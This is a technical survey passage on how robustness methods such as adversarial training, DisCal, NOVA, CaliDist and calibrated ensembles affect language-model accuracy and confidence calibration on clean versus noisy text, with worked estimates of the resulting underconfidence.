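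In one test, researchers gave random labels to 15% of a set of handwritten digits. Ordinary training fitted every label, while adversarial training failed to fit the labels of 997 images, 994 of which had random labels. Ignoring bad labels is useful, but on photographs the robust classifiers also got correctly labelled training images wrong. These were disproportionately images that a classifier is unlikely to get right unless it has trained on them, which suggests that they are rare. The researchers also found pairs of very similar training and test images that the ordinary classifier got right and the robust one got wrong.

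Clean test accuracy fell from 95.3% with ordinary training to 92.8% with mild adversarial training and 81.6% with a stronger version. The study shows that neglecting rare examples contributes to such losses, but it does not show how much of the drop this explains.

Sanyal and colleagues tested only images and synthetic data. A language model could plausibly lose accuracy on rare wording in the same way, including the wording of non-native speakers, and its average accuracy would hide the loss. If 2% of questions use rare wording and accuracy on them falls from 80% to 40%, overall accuracy falls by only 0.8 points, well within the 2-point margin in Brom's audit.

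### Measurements on language models

*Harnessing Non-Adversarial Robustness in Large Language Models* (Zhou, Aleshina and colleagues, 2026) reports both clean and noisy accuracy for three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on nine classification tasks, such as choosing the right ending for a story or spotting threats in online comments. Text noise consisted of keyboard typos, invisible characters and stray markup. Format noise changed the layout around the question, such as by turning "Sentence 1:" into "Sentence [I]-".

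In the invented task of Tsipras and colleagues, random shifts cancel out. Zhou and colleagues found that inside a language model they often don't. Over many noisy copies of a question, the model's scores for the possible answers drift in a consistent direction. Their method estimates this drift and subtracts it:

1. Run the model on clean questions and on noisy copies of them.
2. Record how far each answer's score moved.
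3. Fit a linear formula that predicts the movement from the model's internal state.
4. Subtract the prediction from the scores on every new input.

The method does not need labeled data and does not change the rest of the model. But it also corrects clean inputs, which have no drift to remove, so any correction to them is an error. The original model is a fair control here because a formula fitted without noise would predict no drift and change nothing.

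The table averages the paper's per-task results. Changes are in percentage points of balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on each label. The last column gives the result of the break-even formula.

| Model | Noise | Tasks | Harm from noise | Change on noisy input | Change on clean input | Break-even share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Format | 6 | −22.9 | +13.9 | −4.4 | 24% |
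| Olmo 3 7B | Format | 8 | −15.4 | +10.6 | −3.3 | 24% |
| Qwen 3 8B | Format | 5 | −17.0 | +16.1 | −2.7 | 14% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Text | 6 | −17.7 | +11.1 | −13.4 | 55% |
| Olmo 3 7B | Text | 7 | −23.0 | +11.2 | −11.4 | 50% |
| Qwen 3 8B | Text | 3 | −2.4 | +2.3 | −1.0 | 30% |

The correction recovered much of the accuracy lost to perturbations but reduced accuracy on clean input. For Llama and Olmo under text noise, it would lower overall accuracy unless at least half of all inputs were noisy. Zhou and colleagues describe the loss on clean input as modest and note that the correction is worthwhile when perturbations are frequent.

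Results varied widely between tasks. Clean accuracy fell in 26 of the 35 combinations of model, task and noise, stayed the same in six and rose in three. The worst case was Llama on multiple-choice science questions with text noise, where clean accuracy fell by 36.3 points and noisy accuracy rose by only 2.3. On the same task with format noise, Qwen's noisy accuracy rose by 36.1 points and its clean accuracy did not fall. Each task had only 70 test questions, so one question can change a result by a point or more. The average clean losses for Llama and Olmo under text noise are still unlikely to be due to chance, since their 95% intervals exclude zero.

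The choice of tasks favors the method, because the main results cover only tasks on which noise lowered accuracy by more than 1%. For Llama under format noise, the paper also lists 24 tasks, including some where noise did little harm or even helped. Averaged over all 24, the correction raised accuracy by 2.4 points on noisy input and lowered it by 2.7 points on clean input. The share of noisy inputs needed to break even therefore rises from 24% to 53%.

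The study also offers a small test of whether lack of capacity causes the clean loss. A simpler version of the method subtracts the same constant from a score on every input. If lack of capacity were the cause, the more flexible version should lose less. Among the seven combinations with results for both versions, the more flexible one did better on clean input in four and worse in three. On a story-consistency task, it cut Llama's clean loss under format noise from 10.1 points to 1.9, but for Olmo on the same task under text noise, it turned a clean gain of 2.7 points into a loss of 12.9. Lack of capacity therefore does not consistently explain the clean loss here.

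A penalty on corrections to clean inputs worked better. On the story task, Zhou and colleagues found settings of this penalty at which clean accuracy did not fall.

Fine-tuning on a mixture of clean and noisy examples has produced much smaller accuracy losses. *Fine-Tuning on Noisy Instructions* reports a loss of at most 0.3 points with 50% noise, and Brom's exploratory runs showed none. The clean examples may have the same effect as the penalty, although neither study tested this. The mildness of the noise may matter more, since Tsipras and colleagues found that training against attacks still reduced accuracy when clean images were mixed in.

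These studies all targeted accuracy rather than confidence, so they are indirect evidence about robust calibration training. They suggest that such training can lose almost no accuracy on clean text when it retrains the model on a mix of clean and noisy data, but that a correction learned only from noisy copies can reduce clean accuracy severely.

### Keeping the answer and changing only the confidence

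A calibrator on a frozen model, such as DisCal, leaves accuracy unchanged as long as the system does not use the calibrated confidence to choose between answers. If a program samples several answers and shows the one with the highest calibrated confidence, a calibrator that ranks them badly could cause it to show a wrong answer instead of a right one.

### Repairing the input

Another way to avoid changing the model is to clean up the text before it answers. Agrawal and colleagues tested this method, called self-denoising, on damaged instructions. The model is given a few example repairs, rewrites the instruction, and then does the task with the rewritten version. An iterative version repeats the rewriting until the text stops changing, for up to five rounds.

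They compared this with two LoRA fine-tuning methods. One trains the model to make better repairs, using 2,900 pairs of damaged and clean text. The other, representation alignment, trains it to process a damaged instruction internally in nearly the same way as the clean one. They tested Llama 3 8B and the smaller Flan-T5 Large on three tasks (judging grammar, checking whether a sentence answers a question, and labelling film reviews). An automated search chose the damage that hurt accuracy most, so it is harsher than everyday typos. The table shows the share of clean accuracy that each method lost when the instruction was damaged.

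| Method | Word replacements | Character edits |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 17.4% | 7.7% |
| Representation alignment | 11.3% | 5.3% |
| Repeated self-denoising, no fine-tuning | 12.5% | 1.5% |
| Repeated self-denoising, fine-tuned | 7.2% | 3.0% |

Asking the untuned model to repair the instruction worked best for character edits, which are closest to typos. Fine-tuning the model to make repairs helped with word replacements but doubled the loss on character edits.

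This measure can hide a loss of accuracy on clean instructions, because it divides each method's accuracy on damaged instructions by the same method's accuracy on clean ones. Suppose a model scores 90% on clean instructions and 72% on damaged ones, a relative drop of 20%. If a defence lowers the clean score to 80% and leaves the other at 72%, the drop shrinks to 10%, even though the model is no more accurate on damaged instructions. Agrawal and colleagues report that clean accuracy barely changed under any of their methods, which they explain by saying that none of the methods alters an undamaged instruction much. That makes sense for repair, but representation alignment changes the model itself, so only its measured clean accuracy can show whether it causes a loss.

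Repairing the user's question is riskier than repairing the instruction. If the task is to judge whether a sentence is grammatical, fixing the sentence changes the right answer. A repair might also wrongly change an unusual name or a piece of code. Repairing questions takes more time too, because each one needs at least one extra model run, whereas a developer can repair a fixed instruction once and reuse it.

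### Combining a standard and a robust model

A developer can also keep both models and average their predictions. In *Calibrated ensembles can mitigate accuracy tradeoffs under distribution shift*, Kumar, Ma and colleagues (2022) first fit a temperature to each model on clean data, so that its average confidence matches its accuracy. They then average the two models' probabilities and pick the answer with the highest average.

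The temperatures keep an overconfident model from dominating the average. Suppose there are two possible answers, and the standard model gives A 99% while the robust model gives B 90%. The averages are 54.5% for A and 45.5% for B, so the system picks A. If the standard model is right only 80% of the time when it is this confident, a temperature might lower its 99% to 80%. The averages then become 45% for A and 55% for B, and the system picks B.

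Across 11 tests with natural changes in the data, such as satellite images from new regions, a system combining a standard model and a robust one was more accurate than either model alone. Average accuracy on familiar data was 90.3% for the combined system, 88.7% for the standard model and 86.8% for the robust model. On the changed data, the averages were 74.5%, 65.2% and 72.3%, respectively.

These 11 tests used images and satellite measurements. Two further tests used text. In MNLI, the model judges whether one sentence follows from another, and in CivilComments, whether an online comment is toxic. On these two tests, the combined system recovered most but not all of the lost clean accuracy. The table gives accuracy in percent on familiar data.

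| Dataset | Standard model | Robust model | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 82.9 | 81.5 | 82.8 |
| CivilComments | 92.8 | 86.3 | 91.4 |

On the changed versions of both datasets, the combined system scored between the two models. Earlier researchers had built these versions so that a misleading cue would suggest the wrong answer. In MNLI, for example, words like "not" usually accompany contradictions in the familiar data but not in the changed data. A standard model that relies on such a cue pulls the average towards the wrong answer. Typos are more likely to weaken a cue than to reverse it, and Kumar and colleagues expect averaging to work well when cues are weakened. However, their robust text models learned from reweighted examples and not from noisy copies, so how well the method handles typos remains to be tested. The method also requires running two models for every question.

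## Underconfidence on clean text

A system can keep all its correct answers and still assign them too little confidence. The calibrator DisCal is the best case for studying this because Zhang and colleagues report a model's accuracy and calibration both with and without typos. They tested DeepSeek-7B, an open reasoning model with 7 billion parameters, on GSM8K, a benchmark of school mathematics problems. When they put a one-character error in 30% of the words, accuracy fell from 85.7% to 59.1% and ECE rose from 9.7% to 35.8%.

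These figures also limit the model's average confidence, which can't differ from its accuracy by more than the ECE. Average confidence was at most 95.4% on the clean problems (85.7 + 9.7) and 94.9% on the noisy ones (59.1 + 35.8). If nearly all of the calibration error was overconfidence, as Zhang and colleagues describe the noisy case, the true averages were close to these limits. In that case, the typos lowered accuracy by 26.6 points but average confidence by only about half a point.

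### Averaging over clean and noisy questions

Suppose a calibrator receives no information about how noisy a question is, so it gives clean and noisy questions the same confidence. Training pulls that confidence towards the average accuracy on the training set. If p is the noise share of the training set, the confidence is

$$c = (1-p)\,a_{\text{clean}} + p\,a_{\text{noisy}}$$

where the two a's are the model's accuracies on clean and noisy questions. The signed gap on clean questions is then

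$$c - a_{\text{clean}} = -p\,(a_{\text{clean}} - a_{\text{noisy}})$$

Confidence is too low on clean questions by p times the accuracy gap, and too high on noisy questions by (1 − p) times the gap. The table applies this to accuracies of 85.7% on clean questions and 59.1% on noisy ones. Its results are calculated from those two figures, and nobody has measured them.

| Noise share in training | Confidence | Signed gap, clean | Signed gap, noisy |
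|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 85.7% | 0 | +26.6 |
| 20% | 80.4% | −5.3 | +21.3 |
| 50% | 72.4% | −13.3 | +13.3 |
| 100% | 59.1% | −26.6 | 0 |

Every row has an ECE of 0 on its own training mixture, so a test on that mixture would not reveal the problem.

The same model gives a break-even point for the Brier score. When all answers get the same confidence, a signed gap adds its own square to the Brier score. Compared with a calibrator trained only on clean questions, one trained with noise share p adds p² times the squared accuracy gap on clean questions and removes 1 − (1 − p)² times it on noisy ones. If π is again the share of noisy questions in real use, the noisy training pays off when

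$$\pi > \frac{p}{2}$$

Whatever the size of the accuracy gap, a developer who trains on a set in which half the questions are noisy benefits overall if more than a quarter of real questions are equally noisy. Training only on noisy questions, as Zhang and colleagues do, is beneficial overall only if more than half of real questions are that noisy.

Real calibrators usually receive some information that changes with noise, which reduces the problem but does not remove it. Suppose a calibrator's input includes whether five sampled answers to a question agree. The invented rates below give overall accuracies of about 86% on clean questions and 59% on noisy ones.

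| Five samples | Share of clean questions | Accuracy, clean | Share of noisy questions | Accuracy, noisy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All agree | 85% | 95% | 50% | 90% |
| Some disagree | 15% | 33% | 50% | 28% |

A calibrator trained only on the noisy questions learns to give 90% confidence when the samples agree and 28% when they don't. On clean questions its average confidence is 81%, which is 5 points too low instead of 27. The gap shrinks because most clean questions are easier for the model, so its samples usually agree and the calibrator gives high confidence. The remaining 5 points come from the difference in accuracy between clean and noisy questions with the same agreement result.

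### DisCal's gate and its ceiling

DisCal is a calibrator of this kind. It multiplies the token confidence of the model's first answer by the factor g from the first section, a gate that depends on how well five sampled answers agree. Zhang and colleagues fit the gate only on noisy problems, so p is 1.

Five answers can split in only seven ways, so the gate has seven possible values. Zhang and colleagues list each split with its S (the share of samples with the most common answer) and H (the entropy). The last column follows from the published weights of −3.11 for H and 1.21 for S, plus a constant of 0.90.

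| Split of the five answers | S | H | Gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.0 | 0 | 0.892 |
| 4, 1 | 0.8 | 0.50 | 0.577 |
| 3, 2 | 0.6 | 0.67 | 0.385 |
| 3, 1, 1 | 0.6 | 0.95 | 0.209 |
| 2, 2, 1 | 0.4 | 1.05 | 0.130 |
| 2, 1, 1, 1 | 0.4 | 1.33 | 0.060 |
| 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0.2 | 1.61 | 0.021 |

The gate reaches at most 0.892 when the answers agree, although Zhang and colleagues describe it as approaching 1, which would leave the original confidence intact. Slight variation in the weights across five training runs moved this maximum only between about 0.88 and 0.90.

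The ceiling does no harm if unanimous answers are right 89% of the time or less. If they are right 97% of the time, as they might be on easy, cleanly written problems, DisCal's confidence in them is at least 8 points too low. The ceiling also affects rules that depend on a confidence threshold, so a program that displays only answers with at least 90% confidence would display none of DisCal's.

### Was the doubt in the die question warranted?

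In the die question from the first section, three samples gave the correct answer, 25%, and two gave 100%. DisCal cut the confidence in the first answer from 0.9995 to 0.385. Whether 0.385 is too low depends on how often the first answer is right across all questions with a 3–2 split.

The five samples are interchangeable, so the first one gives the majority answer in 60% of such questions. The first answer is therefore right 60% of the time when the majority answer is right, 40% of the time when the minority answer is right, and never when both are wrong. Suppose the majority answer is right on half of these questions, the minority answer on a fifth, and neither on the rest. The first answer is then right 38% of the time (0.5 × 60% + 0.2 × 40%), which is almost exactly the gate's value.

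A rate like this is plausible for the noisy problems that Zhang and colleagues trained on. The model makes fewer mistakes on clean problems, so the two answers probably include the right one more often. If the majority answer were right on 70% of clean questions with this split and the minority answer on 20%, the first answer would be right half the time, and 0.385 would be more than 11 points too low. The 70% and 20% are only illustrative, because Zhang and colleagues do not report accuracy for each kind of split.

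The typos may not have caused the disagreement. The question asks how much more likely it is, as a percentage, that one roll is greater than 3 than that two rolls in a row are even. The probabilities are 50% and 25%, so the first is 25 percentage points higher but also 100% higher, and the five samples split between these two readings. Zhang and colleagues print the correctly spelt question but give no sampled answers for it. If the model's answers split the same way there, some doubt is warranted because the question is ambiguous, not because of the spelling. DisCal would then cut confidence on the clean version just as much.

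Their other worked example has the same feature. Someone buys a house for $80,000 and spends $50,000 on repairs, which raise its value by 150%, and the task is to find the profit. The five samples gave four different answers, partly because they applied the 150% to different amounts, and DisCal cut the confidence from 0.95 to 0.06.

### Gains on noisy questions

DisCal's benefit on noisy text is large. Zhang and colleagues tested it on elementary arithmetic (SVAMP), GSM8K and competition problems (AIME). The table shows the ECE for each dataset with typos in 30% of the words, averaged over the paper's four main models. The untrained gate has the same form as DisCal, but Zhang and colleagues set its weights by hand (−1, 1 and 0).

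| Questions | Token confidence | Share of samples that agree | Untrained gate | DisCal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVAMP (easy) | 0.22 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.06 |
| GSM8K (medium) | 0.30 | 0.14 | 0.12 | 0.07 |
| AIME (hard) | 0.45 | 0.29 | 0.11 | 0.07 |

DisCal had the lowest ECE of the methods tested in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and question set. It also separated right answers from wrong ones much better than token confidence did, raising average AUROC from 0.61 to 0.78 on SVAMP, from 0.57 to 0.80 on GSM8K and from 0.64 to 0.90 on AIME. So the method does more than lower all confidences by the same amount. On AIME, the gate averaged 0.643 for DeepSeek-7B's right answers and 0.143 for its wrong ones.

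The untrained gate shows how a low ceiling can hurt calibration. Its highest possible value is 0.731, and it was the only method in the table with its worst ECE on the easiest questions. For one model, GLM-Z1-9B, its ECE on SVAMP was 0.180, worse than the 0.163 for raw token confidence. Underconfidence is the likely reason, although Zhang and colleagues do not report the direction of the error. Training raised the ceiling to 0.892 and reduced the ECE to 0.074.

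DisCal's ceiling on calibrated confidence, 0.892, has a visible effect on noisy text too. On AIME, the hardest of the three question sets, DeepSeek-7B's answers with a calibrated confidence above 0.8 were right 91% to 94% of the time. The confidence in these answers was therefore at least 2 to 5 points too low, which is a small error.

The gains shrink when the typos are milder. Zhang and colleagues also tested each of their four kinds of typo separately, still altering 30% of the words. The table shows ECE before and after DisCal.

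| Typo | SVAMP | GSM8K | AIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Substituted character | 0.383 → 0.104 | 0.557 → 0.096 | 0.524 → 0.062 |
| Inserted character | 0.316 → 0.073 | 0.490 → 0.134 | 0.463 → 0.066 |
| Deleted character | 0.138 → 0.106 | 0.181 → 0.118 | 0.275 → 0.104 |
| Swapped neighbours | 0.116 → 0.114 | 0.149 → 0.126 | 0.220 → 0.163 |

Substitutions and insertions often put digits or symbols inside words, while swaps and deletions look more like ordinary typos. With swaps on SVAMP, DisCal raised AUROC from 0.66 to 0.90 but left ECE almost unchanged. The confidences separated correct from incorrect answers much better, but their overall level was still wrong. DisCal had less overconfidence to remove where the model was already fairly well calibrated, and least of all on clean text.

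### What DisCal probably does to clean questions

Zhang and colleagues do not report testing DisCal on clean questions, even in their appendix. Their only results on clean questions are for DeepSeek-7B without a calibrator, which had an accuracy of 85.7% and an ECE of 9.7%.

The model's average confidence on clean GSM8K problems is at most 95.4%, and DisCal multiplies every confidence by 0.892 or less, so the average after calibration is at most 85.1%. Accuracy is 85.7%, so DisCal would leave the model underconfident by at least 0.6 points even if all five samples agreed on every problem.

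The samples will not agree on every problem. Suppose they split 4–1 on a fifth of the clean problems and agree on the rest, with the same token confidence on both. The average gate is then 0.829, the average confidence is about 79%, and the model is underconfident by 6 to 7 points. This assumption is fairly mild. It implies an average entropy of 0.10, while Zhang and colleagues measured 0.24 on GSM8K with typos in only 10% of the words. It also implies that DisCal cuts confidence by about 16 points, while the smallest average cut they report on GSM8K, across two models and three noise levels, is 22 points.

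Underconfidence of 6 or 7 points would still be a smaller error than the 9.7% ECE without a calibrator. On clean GSM8K, DisCal may therefore turn moderate overconfidence into slightly milder underconfidence, which a user who worries most about confident mistakes might prefer. The change looks worse for a model that is already accurate and well calibrated. A model that gets 97% of clean questions right with an average confidence of 98% is overconfident by 1 point, and DisCal would leave it underconfident by at least 9 points.

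Some of this underconfidence may come from the form of the gate, and that part would not count as a clean-data cost. A gate fitted on clean problems would also have a ceiling below 1, though probably a higher one, since unanimous answers to clean problems are more often right. A fair test would be to fit a second gate on clean GSM8K problems and compare both gates on the clean test set. This would need only five samples per clean problem and a fit that takes seconds.

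### Earlier studies of noisy text

The idea of adjusting confidence for noisy text predates DisCal. In *Transferable Post-hoc Calibration on Pretrained Transformers in Noisy Text Classification* (2023), Zhang, Yao and colleagues tested BERT, a small language model, on sorting Twitter messages into six emotions. On clean messages, its accuracy was 93.1% and its ECE was 0.020. With errors in 30% of the words, accuracy fell to 51.6% and ECE rose to 0.291. A temperature fitted on clean text only reduced the noisy ECE to 0.284.

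Their remedy raises the temperature as the text gets noisier:

$$T_{\text{noisy}} = (1 + d)\,T_{\text{clean}}$$

Here d measures how far the model's outputs have moved from those on clean text, for instance by the relative rise in their entropy. If they haven't moved, d is 0 and the temperature stays the same, so in principle the method doesn't affect calibration on clean text. Its average ECE over three tasks, two models and many kinds and levels of noise was 0.046, against 0.096 for the best competing method. These averages cover only noisy text. At the mildest noise level on the emotion task, the method did about as well as its best competitor, so its advantage depended on heavy noise.

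The design has two practical weaknesses on clean text. It measures d by comparing each noisy message with its clean original, which a real service doesn't have. It also averages d over a batch and applies one temperature to every message, which lowers confidence on any clean message in a mostly noisy batch. On a task with two possible answers, BERT's clean temperature was 1.52 and the noise-adjusted one averaged 3.51. A clean message that should get 95% confidence would get 78% at the higher temperature. Avoiding this requires a measure of noise for each input.

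### Image models trained against attacks

The most direct measurements on clean data come from image classifiers. In *Robust Models are less Over-Confident*, Grabinski, Gavrikov and colleagues (2022) compared 71 published models that withstand adversarial attacks with normally trained models of the same design. The robust models were generally less confident, including on clean images, but they were not always better calibrated, especially on clean data. On clean images from two datasets of small photographs, confidence separated right answers from wrong ones about equally well in both groups.

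"Less overconfident" has a particular meaning in their study. They define overconfidence as the average confidence on wrong answers, and underconfidence as the average of 1 minus the confidence on right answers. By this definition, a perfectly calibrated model that gives 80% confidence to every answer has an overconfidence of 0.80 and an underconfidence of 0.20. Lowering all confidences to 60% reduces the overconfidence to 0.60, which looks like progress, but the model now has a signed gap of −20 points. The signed gap can be recovered by weighting each score by how often it applies:

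$$\text{signed gap} = o \cdot P(\text{wrong}) - u \cdot P(\text{right})$$

For the 80% model, this is 0.80 × 0.2 − 0.20 × 0.8 = 0. A fall in o alone does not rule out a clean-data cost.

Four models in the study had unusually low confidence, and they show why a control matters. They were underconfident when they were right and about equally confident when they were wrong. Two of them were robust models, which might suggest that robust training was responsible. The other two were their ordinary counterparts, so the cause was more likely the unusual design that each pair shared. (The controls are not perfect, because some robust models had extra training images that their counterparts lacked.)

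*Calibration Attacks* (Obadinma, Zhu and Guo, 2024) reports clean ECEs for a harder set of photographs with 100 categories. Three robust models from a public leaderboard had ECEs between 0.137 and 0.190, against 0.052 for an undefended model. Robust training may not explain this gap, because the undefended model had a different design and the robust models were also much less accurate. Adversarial training of the undefended design lowered its clean ECE to 0.035, but also lowered its accuracy from 88.1% to 79.0%. For a second design, adversarial training left the clean ECE almost unchanged (0.066 against 0.064).

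These ECEs don't show whether a model is overconfident or underconfident, so even the high values for the leaderboard models might reflect overconfidence. Adversarial training also changes the whole model and uses much harsher perturbations than typos. Still, the results suggest that robust training doesn't have to harm calibration on clean data when it can change both the model's answers and its confidence. A calibrator such as DisCal changes only the confidence, so the model's accuracy on clean questions stays the same, but the calibrator has to estimate that accuracy from noisy examples.

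## Lowering confidence only when the input is noisy

The calibrator DisCal learns only from noisy questions, so it also lowers confidence somewhat on clean ones. A system that could detect damaging noise could lower its confidence only on the affected questions. How much underconfidence this removes depends on how reliably the system detects the noise.

The averaging example from the last section gives a rough idea of how much detecting noise could help. The model gets 85.7% of clean questions and 59.1% of noisy ones right, and training uses equal numbers of both. A calibrator that cannot tell them apart gives clean questions a confidence that is 13.3 points too low on average. A detector that labels each question "clean" or "noisy" with 90% accuracy on both kinds would reduce that error to 4.8 points. The model gets 83.0% of the questions labelled "clean" right and 61.8% of those labelled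 "noisy", so the calibrator learns those two confidences. Nine in ten clean questions then get 83.0% and the rest get 61.8%, for an average of 80.9%.

| Detector accuracy | Signed gap on clean questions |
|---|---|
| 50% (chance) | −13.3 |
| 70% | −11.2 |
| 90% | −4.8 |
| 99% | −0.5 |

These figures assume that the detector's mistakes are unrelated to how hard a question is. A detector that is right 70% of the time removes very little of the gap, so the approach needs a more accurate one.

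### Judging the passages before answering

NOVA applies this idea to retrieval-augmented generation, so its noise is in the passages that a search returns and not in the user's wording. Liu and colleagues found that contradictory passages barely changed the confidence of untrained models, and that irrelevant passages slightly raised it. They wrote three rules for how a model should behave instead:

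- **Conflict independence:** if the passages contradict each other, ignore them and answer from what the model learned in training, with a confidence to match.
- **Noise invariance:** ignore irrelevant passages, so that the answer and confidence are the same as without them.
- **Parametric fallback:** if no passage helps, answer from the model's own knowledge.

Noise invariance is the rule that would prevent a clean-data cost, because it requires confidence to survive harmless noise.

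The training questions come from HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the misleading and irrelevant passages. Each question came with three passages, and each set fell into one of three groups: the correct passage with at least one that contradicted it, the correct passage with harmless ones, or no correct passage. The model had to label each passage, judge whether the passages agreed on an answer, and then give its answer and confidence. Besides the filters described in the first section, Liu and colleagues required the reasoning to apply the rules, and they balanced the three groups in the final 1,945 examples.

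Judging the passages is hard. In the filtering, only 32% to 46% of correctly formatted responses had every judgement right, depending on the model. Training improved the accuracy of passage judgements by about 10% for two models and 5% for the other two, so mistakes probably remain common.

The table shows the average ECE on four question sets for the four open models, which have 7 or 8 billion parameters. The DeepSeek models are versions of Llama and Qwen trained to imitate DeepSeek's larger reasoning model.

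| Model | Untrained | Rules in the prompt only | Fine-tuned without the judgements | NOVA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.411 | 0.314 | 0.353 | 0.266 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.366 | 0.323 | 0.315 | 0.264 |
| DeepSeek-Llama 8B | 0.407 | 0.373 | 0.440 | 0.311 |
| DeepSeek-Qwen 7B | 0.437 | 0.388 | 0.517 | 0.344 |
| Average | 0.405 | 0.350 | 0.406 | 0.296 |

The average fell by 10.9 percentage points, which Liu and colleagues report as a 10.9% in-domain improvement. Their 8.0% out-of-domain improvement is also in percentage points (0.277 to 0.198). They measured it on two of the same question sets with five passages per question instead of three, so "out of domain" here means more passages, not a new subject. Passages from real search software gave larger gains of 14.6 and 19.1 points.

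Fine-tuning on the same answers and confidences without the judgements did not help on average, so the benefit depends on the model assessing its input first. About half of the gain came from putting the rules in the prompt, which needs no training. The ECE after training was still poor, at about 0.3.

None of this shows what happens when the model receives only the correct passage. Before training, DeepSeek-Llama's average ECE in that condition was 0.108, close to Llama's, but Liu and colleagues give no accuracy figures for it. Their main results for trained models omit the condition, so we can't compare accuracy or calibration before and after training. The training examples omit it too, since every group contains at least one unhelpful passage.

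The closest evidence comes from an ablation on two models. Liu and colleagues sorted the test questions by how many passages pointed to an answer, then replaced the untrained model's responses with NOVA's in one group at a time and scored all the questions together. When they replaced only the group with a single useful passage, ECE fell from 0.411 to 0.377 for Llama and from 0.366 to 0.346 for Qwen. These were the smallest improvements of the three groups, as one would expect if harmless noise leaves less to correct.

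AUROC also rose, from 0.605 to 0.631 for Llama and from 0.730 to 0.758 for Qwen. If training had lowered the models' confidence in many right answers in this group, those answers would have ranked below overconfident wrong answers elsewhere, and AUROC would probably have fallen. Serious harm on clean data therefore seems unlikely, but pooled scores cannot rule out a small effect. A direct test would give the trained model each question with and without the irrelevant passages and compare its confidence in the two cases.

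The conflict rule has a different drawback, which is that it can make a model discard good evidence. One test question asks which planet Maggie's alien father comes from in an episode of *The Simpsons*. The correct passage names Rigel VII, and two false ones name Blargon-7 and Omicron Persei 8. Before the training, Llama answered "Omicron Persei 8" with 80% confidence. Afterwards, it detected the contradiction, ignored all three passages and answered "Xenon Prime" with 10% confidence. The lower confidence is much better, but the answer is still wrong even though the right one was in the prompt. Llama is also the model that lost about 5 points of accuracy after training, though Liu and colleagues don't say whether this rule was responsible. They describe the rule as a trade-off that favours cautious confidence over finding the correct passage.

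NOVA has no rule for misspelt questions. An equivalent method for typos would need training examples of both harmless and damaging typos. In the rice question from the first section, "mcuh" for "much" should not change the model's confidence, but a garbled number of grams should lower it.

### Testing how easily an answer changes

CaliDist relies on how well the answer holds up against misleading text, so it doesn't have to judge the input. Stable answers are more often right. Jawad and Caragea found that accuracy was often above 80% or 90% when the answer rarely changed, and that it dropped sharply as changes became more frequent.

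Suppose the model gives its original answer with confidence P, then answers k versions of the question that contain distracting text. The method calculates two numbers:

- μ is the average confidence of the distracted answers, counting an answer as 0 if it matches the original.
- δ is the difference between P and the average confidence of all the distracted answers.

It combines them into a reliability score:

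$$\lambda_{\text{raw}} = \frac{1-\mu}{\delta + \epsilon}$$

Here ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The method rescales the score to a range of 0 to 10 and converts it to a multiplier between 0 and 1:

$$\text{new confidence} = \frac{P}{1+e^{-\beta(\lambda-\alpha)}}$$

The two fitted numbers, α and β, set where the curve rises and how steeply. These invented examples show the score before rescaling:

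| Case | Original confidence | Distracted answers | μ | δ | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 0.95 | Same at 0.93, same at 0.91 | 0 | 0.03 | 33 |
| Shaky | 0.95 | New at 0.80, same at 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 3 |
| Reversed | 0.95 | New at 0.950, new at 0.948 | 0.949 | 0.001 | 51 |

The steady answer keeps more of its confidence than the shaky one, as intended. The third case shows a weakness in the formula. The answer changed both times, but it gets the highest score because the model was equally confident in its new answers, so δ is almost zero. Jawad and Caragea say that frequent changes drive the score towards zero, but a very small δ can outweigh them. It is unclear how often this happens in practice.

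On average, CaliDist cut ECE from 23% to 7%. It does more than lower every confidence by a similar amount, since it also raised an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model's average AUROC on four datasets from 0.62 to 0.70. Temperature scaling left the same model's average ECE on seven datasets at 24.1%, compared with 5.2% or less with CaliDist.

CaliDist needs at least one extra model call for every label the model did not choose, so a task with three labels takes at least three runs and a task with ten takes at least ten. This is still less computation than the self-consistency methods that Jawad and Caragea tested, which sample 15 answers per question. On a task with pairs of scientific sentences, CaliDist processed about a fifth as much text as those methods.

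Because Jawad and Caragea fit α and β on the original questions, the multiplier can stay close to 1 where the model is already well calibrated on clean text. They also found that settings from easier tasks worked on harder ones. The risk of underconfidence arises when a developer fits the settings on hard or noisy questions and uses them on easy, clean ones. Jawad and Caragea's main results don't include misspelt questions, so it is still unclear whether harmless typos change the score.

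Because the multiplier cannot exceed 1, CaliDist cannot correct confidence that is already too low. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash appears to be an example. When it stated its confidence as a percentage on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the right ending for a passage, its ECE was 22.6% both before and after CaliDist, whichever style of distracting text Jawad and Caragea used.

Most of that error was probably underconfidence. The model's token probabilities on the same dataset had an ECE of 9.9% and a Brier score of 0.096, as one would expect from a model that is nearly always certain and wrong about 10% of the time. Since confidence cannot exceed 100%, overconfidence can account for at most 10 points of ECE in a model that is right 90% of the time. The other 12 or 13 points would have to come from underconfidence.

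### Penalising instability without doubt

Hiremath and Hiremath (2026), in *Sensitivity-Uncertainty Alignment in Large Language Models*, build a similar idea into training. Their score for each input is S − λH. Sensitivity, S, is how much the model's probabilities change on average when the input is reworded without changing its meaning. Entropy, H, is how spread out the probabilities are, and it is 0 when one answer has all the probability. The weight λ is 1 by default and is unrelated to CaliDist's reliability score. A positive score means the model's predictions are unstable but its confidence doesn't reflect this.

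The training loss has three parts:

$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \alpha L_{\text{cons}} + \beta\,\max(0,\; S - \lambda H)$$

The task term rewards a high probability for the right answer on clean text. The consistency term, L_cons, brings the predictions for an input and its perturbed copy closer together. The last term penalises sensitivity that exceeds entropy. The weights are α and β.

For a yes-or-no question with a sensitivity of 0.3 and λ set to 1, 95% confidence gives an entropy of 0.20, so the last term is 0.10. At 91% confidence, the entropy reaches 0.30 and the term is 0, as it also is at 60%. Hiremath and Hiremath present this as an advantage because the loss doesn't penalize justified caution, but it doesn't penalize unjustified caution either.

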